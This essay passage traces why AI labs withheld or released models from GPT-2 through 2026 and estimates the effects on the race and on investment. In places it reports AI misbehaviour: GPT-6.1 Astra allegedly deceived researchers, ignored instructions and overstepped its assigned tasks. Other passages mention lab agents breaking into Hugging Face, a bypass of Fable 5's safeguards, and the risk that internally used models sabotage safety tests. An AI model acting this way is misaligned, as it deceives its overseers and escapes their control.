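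OpenAI held back its best model partly to avoid a race, but during the same months it launched a weaker one that started a race. The two decisions were consistent with OpenAI's belief that the danger comes from powerful models and that people should be introduced to them gradually. But rivals had to decide how to respond to a popular product, and it made little difference to them that the underlying model was a year old.

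Some people could also use GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it. Microsoft confirmed on 14 March that Bing had been running on an early version of the model, so people on Bing's waiting list could use it up to five weeks before the announcement. Some testers may have had it sooner. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, Toner testified that Microsoft had released a version of an OpenAI model without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies had created to review risky models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had told the New York Times in 2024 about an unapproved test of GPT-4 in Bing in India.

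### One lab from two, and fewer papers

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain, the research group behind much of its language work, with DeepMind. The two labs had partly competed for staff and computing power, and each had built large language models and chatbots. Demis Hassabis became head of the combined lab, Google DeepMind, and Dean became Google's chief scientist. Their first joint project became the Gemini family of models. The merger tied DeepMind's work much more closely to Google's product plans.

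Google became more secretive about its research at the same time. The Washington Post reported that in February Dean told researchers to share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. He said this was because OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Google had published the transformer in 2017. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic.

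OpenAI made a similar change. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 had given the model's size and training settings. The GPT-4 report left out the size, design, training data and amount of computing, for competitive and safety reasons.

Before ChatGPT, Google had typically published its methods, which helped competitors, but had not released its chatbots to the public. After the launch, it released chatbots and kept more of its methods secret. If Ben Cottier was right that news of what GPT-3 could do sped up imitators more than anything else, withholding papers should slow rivals more than withholding products had. It also harms outside researchers more, since they can no longer check or build on the work. Google's reason for the new secrecy was commercial, so the secrecy is little evidence of how careful Google was with the models themselves.

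### Why a single launch changed so much

ChatGPT affected rival labs mainly by changing what they stood to lose by waiting and by launching. As they complained at the time, it was not a technical breakthrough.

ChatGPT's launch proved that people wanted a chatbot. Until then, the public evidence had suggested otherwise. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot in August 2022, to little interest, and on 15 November it launched Galactica, a language model for scientists. Galactica made up research, and Meta took it down after three days. A Google executive could have concluded from these releases that people would reject a chatbot that made things up. ChatGPT, launched two weeks after Galactica, also made things up, but millions of people accepted it. Its users also showed Google uses that Dean says the company had overlooked.

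OpenAI also drew the first criticism. Some AI researchers accused it of recklessness, New York's schools banned ChatGPT, and people on both the left and the right complained about its politics. None of this did the company lasting damage. Companies that released chatbots later could expect journalists to compare the chatbots' mistakes with ChatGPT's, whereas in 2020 journalists would have compared them with Tay's. This only partly protected Google, as the reaction to Bard's telescope answer shows, but it was more protection than the company had before.

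The biggest change for Google was that its search advertising income was now at risk whether or not it launched a chatbot. Before a rival offered a good one, launching meant risking some of that income for an uncertain new product. Economists describe a related problem in which established firms gain less than newcomers from a new product because it partly replaces their existing sales. When a newcomer is about to take those sales anyway, the established firm has more to gain than the newcomer.

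Microsoft had the opposite incentives. It had a small share of the search market and told investors in February that each percentage point it gained would be worth $2 billion a year in advertising. A chatbot that damaged the search business would mostly hurt Google. This helps explain why Microsoft moved before Google, even though Microsoft was the one that had been humiliated by Tay.

Investors then made it harder for labs to keep holding models back. Microsoft had been negotiating its $10 billion deal with OpenAI since the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT launched, but the product's success made the deal look much less risky. BuzzFeed's share price more than doubled after it announced that it would use OpenAI's tools. A chief executive who had held back a comparable model now had to explain why to shareholders and to employees who could leave for a start-up, as De Freitas and Shazeer had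 done a year earlier, when leaving was a bigger risk.

Google shortened its reviews even though none of these changes had made any chatbot safer. That fits the view that Google had held back its models for fear of embarrassment and lost revenue better than the view that it feared what users might do with them.

### Was the change coming anyway?

OpenAI's schedule is the best argument that ChatGPT's launch mattered less than it seems. The company planned to release GPT-4 early in 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it, and it released the model 104 days after ChatGPT. Microsoft was already testing a chatbot in Bing and had strong commercial reasons to launch it. If OpenAI had not released a chatbot using its older model, the public would probably have had a stronger one by March, and Google would have faced the same threat to search three or four months later than it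 did.

That launch might have been a greater shock, because people would have gone from almost no experience of such systems to GPT-4. OpenAI would also have had no feedback from ChatGPT's users. This counts in favour of the November release, but it doesn't account for what rivals would have done with three more months without pressure to hurry.

Character.AI, De Freitas and Shazeer's company, opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT launched. Anyone could already talk to a descendant of the work behind LaMDA, yet Google did not declare an emergency. The service offered conversations with invented characters and warned users that the characters made things up, so few people saw it as a substitute for search. This suggests that public access to a good chatbot was not enough to start a race. Rivals reacted when one became popular as a general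 assistant.

Google's intentions are the hardest to judge. In October 2025 Pichai said that in a different world the company would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later. Google's conduct in November 2022 better fits Gaurav Nemade's view that it would not have launched without pressure from OpenAI. It still limited outsiders to narrow demos of LaMDA and Imagen, and at that pace a general chatbot was more than a few months away. Even if Pichai is wrong, the change would still have come soon, because GPT-4 and Bing would have put that pressure on Google by spring 2023.

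A longer wait would have required OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all to hold back, and by late 2022 only Anthropic was trying to. OpenAI needed revenue and already had a release date for GPT-4. Its executives had set the two-week deadline because they thought they were already in an arms race. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* says OpenAI "accidentally started" one, which is fair about the scale of the reaction, since nobody at the company foresaw it.

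## Models withheld after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

Labs kept withholding models after ChatGPT despite competition, even as Google accepted more risk in releasing chatbots and Anthropic launched Claude. In 2024 OpenAI held back a voice cloner and a video generator, both outside its main business. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a general model stronger than any they were selling.

### Voice Engine and Sora

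Voice Engine, which OpenAI developed in late 2022, could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI described it in a blog post in March 2024 but gave it only to a small group of partners, because it feared impersonation, especially in an election year. A year later it still had not released the tool to the public. OpenAI did use the same model commercially for the preset voices in ChatGPT, and withheld only the ability to copy a particular person's voice.

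Others had already released voice cloning. The start-up ElevenLabs opened its service in January 2023, fourteen months before OpenAI's post, and within weeks people on 4chan were using it to make fake recordings of celebrities saying abusive things. Withholding OpenAI's model could not keep voice cloning from the public, though it did prevent OpenAI from being associated with the fakes.

Sora, which makes short videos from a written description, took less time to reach the public. OpenAI showed sample videos in February 2024 and let safety testers and some artists and film-makers try the model. In June, Luma, a small American company, opened a similar video generator to everyone. In October, OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said the company still had to improve the model, deal with impersonation and find enough computing power. OpenAI released a faster version to paying ChatGPT users on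 9 December, almost ten months after announcing Sora. Of Weil's three reasons, only impersonation is about safety, so not all of the delay counts as restraint.

A rival's launch had hurried Google and Anthropic in 2023, but competition did not make OpenAI release Voice Engine. Voice cloning was a sideline for OpenAI, and no competitor could threaten its main business by offering it. Waiting did little commercial harm, so both cases are weak evidence of what a lab would do with its most valuable model.

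### Written thresholds and who can change them

Until 2023 executives decided releases case by case. That September Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the labs' safety frameworks. These frameworks name dangerous abilities before any model has them and list the safeguards a company will need once a model does. This narrows the executives' decision to whether a model has crossed the threshold for one of those abilities and whether the safeguards are good enough.

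One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, concerns AI that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. The company can still release a model that reaches this threshold, but it promises to do so only with filters, access controls and protection against theft of the weights.

The first version also had a stricter rule. Anthropic committed to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member as preferring flexibility to "tying [ourselves]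 to the mast".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promises to follow them where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This kind of conditional cooperation can work in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

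OpenAI had adopted a similar exception in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It can relax a requirement if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly discloses the change and judges that overall risk will not rise much.

A company that writes its own thresholds can reword them. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In April 2026 one threshold covered models able to "significantly help" capable groups create new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its newest model acknowledged that, read very literally, many models already did this by making such groups more productive, and said the company would probably revise the wording. By July the threshold covered only models that could stand in for one of a few hundred leading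 specialists. But the new wording was stricter about damage, because it included weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, while the old wording included only those that could do far more. Anthropic had a sensible reason for the change and announced it in advance, but it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

According to GovAI, the laws that drew on these documents include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. California requires large developers to publish a framework but mostly lets them choose the thresholds.

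### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and said it would not make the model generally available. This was the largest case of a lab holding back a model since ChatGPT. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the System Card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had judged the risk of catastrophe low under that policy. Its executives withheld the model at their own discretion, much as OpenAI's had withheld GPT-2.

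They did so largely because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them, and worked out how to exploit many, without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

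Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals. It also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*.

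Anthropic planned to give defenders a head start. Attackers and defenders can use the same tool to find the same flaw, so a delay helps if defenders find it first and have time to fix it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities before long. A head start helps less if maintainers cannot keep up with the flaws being found, and ERP Today reports that by June Anthropic thought the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and repairing them.

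### From a withheld model to a withheld ability

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic describes it as a "Mythos-class" model, at least roughly as strong as Mythos Preview. When a filter detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Approved organisations could use the same model with some of the filters lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

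The restraint therefore lasted longer for some abilities than for others. The public waited nine weeks for the model's help with ordinary coding and research, or fifteen weeks counting from 24 February, when Anthropic first gave its own staff an early version of Mythos Preview. The public still cannot freely use the model's hacking skills. Since October, qualified security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for its own models, giving unrestricted access only to vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

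Anthropic's conduct fits its stated fear of misuse fairly well. It had said in April that a wider release would depend on better safeguards, and in the month before launch it doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. The filters annoyed customers by blocking harmless questions. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks, which it said had real drawbacks. It was not reacting to a rival's launch, as it had been when it released Claude in 2023. Axios reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5 beat OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models on every benchmark.

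Other explanations for withholding Mythos Preview are less flattering to Anthropic. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that some observers saw the emphasis on danger as a way to persuade the market that Anthropic had the most powerful technology, though it considers the split into two versions reasonable. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve Mythos Preview widely, in which case it gave up less by withholding it. The model cost two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5, and even in June Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions after two weeks until it had more capacity.

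The marketing explanation does not account for the flaws. Outside maintainers confirmed and repaired the examples that Anthropic published. For many other unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that does not reveal the details now but will let the company prove later that it knew them.

The US government then temporarily stopped the release. On 12 June, citing national security, it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of American export controls for such a purpose.

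The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was minor and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, adds that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the ban did not protect anyone from that technique. The government lifted the ban on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained another filter, and public access resumed the next day.

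### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI reached a similar level of hacking ability some months later. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, reported early signs that its coming model, Astra, might cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated this highly. Crossing the threshold led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, but it still released GPT-6 Astra that month.

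Later in September OpenAI did cancel a release, for another reason. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version planned for October, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Journal's findings that in internal tests the model had not followed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

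OpenAI was worried about the model's own behaviour, so its decision was closer to Google's treatment of LaMDA than to its own treatment of GPT-2. But GPT-6.1 Astra could take actions, whereas LaMDA could only say something offensive or false. Gangwar reports that Astra's main improvement was to be in handling tasks without human help. Customers would pay for this ability, but it also makes disobedience hardest to catch.

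The shelving is good evidence that a lab can still cancel a planned launch of a strong model. It is harder to say how much OpenAI gave up by doing so. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. Users therefore waited perhaps a month or two longer for an improved model, although in September OpenAI could not have been sure it would have a replacement so soon. The company also had its reputation to consider, because its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, in July, and a second public failure would have been very damaging. Outsiders cannot judge how far the model fell short of the required standard, since the tests were OpenAI's own.

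### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

By November some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that tests and filters would be enough for the next models. Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates for the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

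Mills does not name her sources, and alarmed staff have more reason than others to speak to a reporter. But she has many sources, and neither company denied the main point. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may hold back even when this costs it money. There is also public evidence that the unreleased models are strong. A mathematician at Anthropic used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

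Keeping a model for internal use would protect the public, because criminals could not misuse it and competitors could not train their own models on its answers. The company would also avoid relying on filters that some user will eventually get past.

The same policy could speed up research, because staff would still have the model's help and could also use the chips that would have served customers. Suppose an internal model makes a lab's progress 25% faster, and the public always gets a model six months after the staff do. The public would then be behind by what used to be seven and a half months of progress, instead of six. If the public never gets the model, the gap keeps growing.

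There was little sign of such a speed-up in the spring. In the System Card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not yet compress two years of AI progress into one, its test for dramatic acceleration. The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI doing the company's research. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

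Internal use also carries risks that withholding a model from the public does not reduce. Anthropic says in its policy that, in the near term, the risk of serious sabotage by a misaligned model applies mostly to models used heavily inside AI companies, because they could influence how their successors are trained and what the safety tests show. For this reason, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely, a step it had not taken with any earlier model. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which a model has access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Outside researchers, customers and regulators find many of the faults in released models, but they would have no chance to find faults in models used only internally.

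Keeping every frontier model internal would be hard to finance, since sales of the current model help pay for the next. Mills describes a compromise that some insiders favour: companies would sell products for science, mathematics or business that use the strongest models, without giving customers the models themselves. Fable 5 is already a partial version of this. The compromise would preserve much of the revenue, and therefore much of the pressure to keep building.

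### How the later cases compare with 2019 to 2022

| Model | Who could use it meanwhile | Main reasons given | When the public got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine (March 2024) | A small group of partners | Impersonation | Not within a year |
| Sora (February 2024) | Safety testers, some artists and film-makers | Quality, impersonation, computing power | After almost 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Over 50 organisations, later about 200 | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | A model of the same class after 9 weeks, with the riskiest abilities blocked |
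| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's own testers | Failed alignment tests | Never, but a successor came out in November |

The abilities that lead labs to withhold models have become much more dangerous. In 2019 OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write spam and fake news, which they could already do by hand, whereas very few people can do what Mythos Preview did to OpenBSD.

The evidence for withholding Mythos Preview is also better than it was for GPT-2. OpenAI had to guess what people would do with GPT-2, and it found no strong evidence of misuse in nine months. Anthropic could point to specific flaws that other organisations then repaired. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public has little beyond OpenAI's statements and press reports, about as much as it had for Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude in 2022.

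Leads remained short. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. The two companies use different tests, so this gap is only a rough measure of Anthropic's lead in hacking ability. The gap is about as long as the six months two students needed to copy GPT-2, although matching Mythos Preview took one of the richest AI companies in the world.

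Each month of waiting probably costs labs far more than it used to, because these models now earn billions of dollars. The waits have also become shorter. GPT-2's full release took nine months and GPT-4's testing took seven, compared with nine weeks for a Mythos-class model. Anthropic earned nothing from Claude while it waited in 2022. It later reduced the cost of waiting, first by charging selected partners and then by selling everything except the riskiest abilities.

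Labs continued to withhold some models after ChatGPT, but its launch seems to have removed some of their reasons for doing so. Anthropic says it held back a model in 2022 mainly to avoid starting a race, but none of the four later decisions was made mainly for that reason. Labs now hold models back when they can name a specific danger, and usually only until they have a safeguard that lets them sell the model.

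Labs have also begun to report holding back development, which none claimed to do between 2019 and 2022. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said in November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Such a rule would apply months before there was a model to release.

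## Whether holding back releases slowed AI development

Holding back a model can delay both the public's use of that kind of model and the arrival of more capable ones. Release dates give a fair estimate of the first delay. Estimating the second means guessing what investors, researchers and rivals would have done if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had launched sooner, and informed people's estimates differ several-fold.

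### How long the public waited

When a lab withholds a model, the public waits until the lab relents or somebody else offers a comparable one. Access delay is therefore roughly the shorter of two times:

access delay ≈ min(time until the developer releases the model, time until someone else releases a comparable one)

Both times start on the date the developer could first have released the model. If people can already get a comparable model elsewhere, the delay is zero, however long the developer waits.

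| Model and starting date | Until the developer released it | Until someone else released a comparable model | Access delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, announced February 2019 | Nearly 9 months | About 6 months (OpenGPT-2) | About 6 months |
| LaMDA, demonstrated May 2021 | 22 months (Bard's waiting list) | 16 months (Character.AI) or 18 months (ChatGPT) | At most 16 to 18 months |
| Imagen, published May 2022 | About 20 months (ImageFX) | 3 months (Stable Diffusion) | About 3 months |
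| Claude, trained between spring and late summer 2022 | 6 to 12 months | 3 to 9 months (ChatGPT) | 3 to 9 months |

Google kept LaMDA and Imagen from general use for about the same time, but the public waited much longer for a chatbot than for an image generator. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion within three months of the Imagen paper, while nobody offered a popular general chatbot until a year and a half after Google demonstrated LaMDA.

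These figures depend on which models count as comparable. GPT-2 is the easiest to match, because OpenGPT-2 scored about as well on most tests. Stable Diffusion probably followed detailed prompts less well than Imagen, so people who needed that precision waited longer than three months. Character.AI offered conversations with invented characters, so anyone who wanted help with work had to wait for ChatGPT.

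The length of LaMDA's delay depends just as much on the starting date. Counting from the technical paper of January 2022, instead of the demonstration in May 2021, cuts it to between 8 and 10 months. Sundar Pichai told Cheeky Pint that in some other universe Google had probably shipped a product version of LaMDA "nine months later or something like that". He had just mentioned the engineer who thought the chatbot was sentient. If he was counting from that episode, in the spring of 2022, Google would have launched in early 2023, still after ChatGPT.

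Withholding a model probably also encouraged others to release similar ones sooner. Jack Clark suspects that some people copied GPT-2 because OpenAI had withheld it. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI because Google would not launch their chatbot, and rumours of Claude helped speed up ChatGPT's launch. The table is a reasonable record of how long people waited, but a lab could not use it to predict how long rivals would take to match the next model it withheld, especially one it kept completely secret.

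Adding up the delays would count some months twice, because Google and Anthropic were both holding back chatbots in the autumn of 2022, and ChatGPT ended both waits. If Google had released a good chatbot in January 2022, Anthropic's decision that summer to hold back its own would hardly have delayed the public's access to one.

### The largest training runs kept growing

The labs that held back models kept training bigger ones. Ben Cottier estimates that OpenAI finished training GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, around October 2019, before it published GPT-2 in full. Google finished PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, six months after Pichai presented LaMDA, and OpenAI finished GPT-4 while people were still waiting for access to DALL-E 2.

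Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in *Training compute of frontier AI models* that the computing used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. Its best estimate for the period after February 2022 was 4.4-fold a year. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 11.8, and Epoch could not rule out an acceleration.

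Training GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra took about as many arithmetic operations as a projection from GPT-3 would suggest. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ operations and published it in May 2020. If the number used for the largest model had grown four- to five-fold a year from then on, it would have reached 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ by March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ by December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra came out. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ and Gemini Ultra about 5 × 10²⁵. PaLM is also close to the projection. Epoch also checked whether Gemini Ultra was unusually large by Google's earlier standards and found no decisive evidence that it was.

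The growth has continued at about the same rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated November) puts it at fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020.

The largest training runs therefore grew about as fast before ChatGPT's launch as after it, which is strong evidence that the labs withholding models were not also holding back on training. It is weaker evidence that the launch made no difference. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 before ChatGPT existed, so Gemini Ultra is the only one of these models that the launch could have affected. Growth would also look steady if the launch had prevented a slowdown. Epoch estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, or about 150-fold in four years, and investors might have refused to pay that much without a popular product.

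Sales of AI chips did surge after the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about six-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This surge is the best sign in Epoch's data that the launches drew in resources that labs could also use for development, though part of it came from Nvidia's new H100 chip, and companies also use such chips to serve customers.

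### Investment before and after ChatGPT

Total investment in AI fell in the year after ChatGPT's launch. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives these worldwide figures in billions of dollars. The total includes private investment, acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings.

| Year | Private investment in AI companies | Total corporate investment in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 145 | 361 |
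| 2022 | 113 | 253 |
| 2023 | 104 | 201 |
| 2024 | 151 | 253 |
| 2025 | 345 | 582 |

The decline in investment began in 2022, before ChatGPT launched, so it had some other cause. Investment might have fallen further in 2023 without ChatGPT. The investment figures also cover far more than language models. Even in 2025, companies working on generative AI, which produces text, images and other media, received only about half of the private investment.

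Google's own spending was slow to respond too. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent $31.5 billion on property and equipment in 2022 and $32.3 billion in 2023 (Alphabet, 2024). But in the last quarter of 2023 it spent $11.0 billion, 45% more than in the same quarter of 2022.

Google's large spending increases came later. In April 2026 Pichai said on the Cheeky Pint podcast that the company's capital spending had risen from $30 billion a year to about $180 billion. By October the company expected to spend $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). It spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Rijo (2026) calculates was 121% of the cash its operations brought in (*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

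Other companies also increased their spending. Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown 70% a year since GPT-4 came out, to nearly $500 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. Anthropic, which had kept Claude private in 2022, spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

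ChatGPT's launch does not account for all of this. OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 early in 2023 anyway, and companies made most of the investment after they had seen stronger models and paying customers. Alphabet's spending also supports its cloud business, whose revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

A fairer measure is how much sooner the spending began. Suppose the launch brought the boom forward by three or four months, roughly the gap between ChatGPT and GPT-4. With spending growing 70% a year, the five companies would have spent 12% to 16% less in 2025 without the early start, or about $60 billion to $80 billion less. If the launch brought the boom forward by a full year, they would have spent 41% less, or about $200 billion. How much of the spending to credit to ChatGPT therefore depends mostly on when another product would have started the same boom.

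### How a launch can speed up research

The most obvious way a launch speeds up research is financial. A popular product brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and larger training runs. Withholding a model mostly blocks this funding, since few investors will pay for what they cannot see. But Google could fund PaLM from its advertising income, and Anthropic had investors willing to wait for returns, so neither needed a launch to keep training.

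A launch also attracts researchers and engineers to the field, and competition between employers encourages these workers to work on whatever is selling. Holding back a release can have a similar effect if it drives staff to leave and found competitors, as it did at Google.

User feedback improves models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and used them, along with additional human ratings, to train GPT-4's reward models. Most of the prompts in one part of GPT-4's safety training also came from OpenAI's customers. The same data made GPT-4 both safer and more useful, so a lab that gives up this feedback ends up with a model that is somewhat less safe and less useful.

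Users can also show a company which abilities are improving fastest. Pichai said that the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and GPT-4 may have been more obvious to people writing code, and that OpenAI was lucky to see this through GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns. He thought Google might have missed that signal. If so, keeping its chatbots private may have led Google to underestimate its own technology.

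Labs can imitate a model that hasn't been released, because a good research paper can supply some of the publicity that Cottier thought sped up copies of GPT-3. Google published papers on Meena and LaMDA, so withholding the models did little to prevent imitation. Anthropic withheld Claude and also kept its methods private, which did more to prevent imitation until rumours of Claude reached OpenAI.

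### OpenAI's forecasts about GPT-4

Before it launched GPT-4, OpenAI tried to estimate how much the release would speed up its rivals. In the system card, it defined "acceleration risk" as the danger that competition would lower safety standards, spread bad practices and make advanced AI arrive sooner.

OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect specific indicators of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter publicity campaign than GPT-3's.

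OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the additional delay. The company said recent launches showed that quiet publicity has limited effect, particularly when a product makes new abilities easy to use. That description fits ChatGPT's quiet launch, though OpenAI did not name it.

OpenAI separately concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot two days after GPT-4 came out, but must have started working on the bot much earlier.

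The forecasts are useful because OpenAI commissioned them before the launch, when nobody could adjust a prediction to fit what happened. But OpenAI called the forecasting method experimental and published only the direction of the predicted effects, not their size. A six-month delay would count as reducing acceleration whether it slowed rivals by a week or by five months. The prediction about delay also can't be checked, because OpenAI did not wait.

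### Weeks or months of progress

In January 2023, Paul Christiano and a commenter each put a number on the effect of ChatGPT's launch in the discussion of Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Christiano, who had worked on RLHF, was defending that work. The commenter argued that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

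Christiano at first thought this unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT had such an effect because of "a big mismatch between people's perceptions of LM [language model] abilities and reality", and that something, probably GPT-4, would have closed that gap sooner or later. He therefore thought it made more sense to ask how much investment the launch had brought forward, and by how long. He still acknowledged that launching ChatGPT might have been "a really destructive decision".

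The two then came closer to agreeing. The commenter guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano found that plausible and thought a lasting increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Allowing for the launch's other effects, he estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if the launch hadn't happened. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, reasoning that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and that there was a small chance the launch had made the race much worse.

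Another participant thought the investment total was far too high and suggested about $50 billion for the largest companies. Stanford's later figure of $201 billion is at the bottom of the commenter's range. However, that figure includes acquisitions, which often just change a company's owner, and excludes what firms such as Google spend on their own research. Total investment fell by $52 billion that year, so nobody could pick out a $10 billion effect from the total.

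A simple model helps to explain the disagreement. Suppose AI progresses at one speed until a chatbot becomes popular and at a faster speed afterwards. Postponing the launch then postpones every later advance by

delay in later advances = delay in launch × (1 − slower speed ÷ faster speed)

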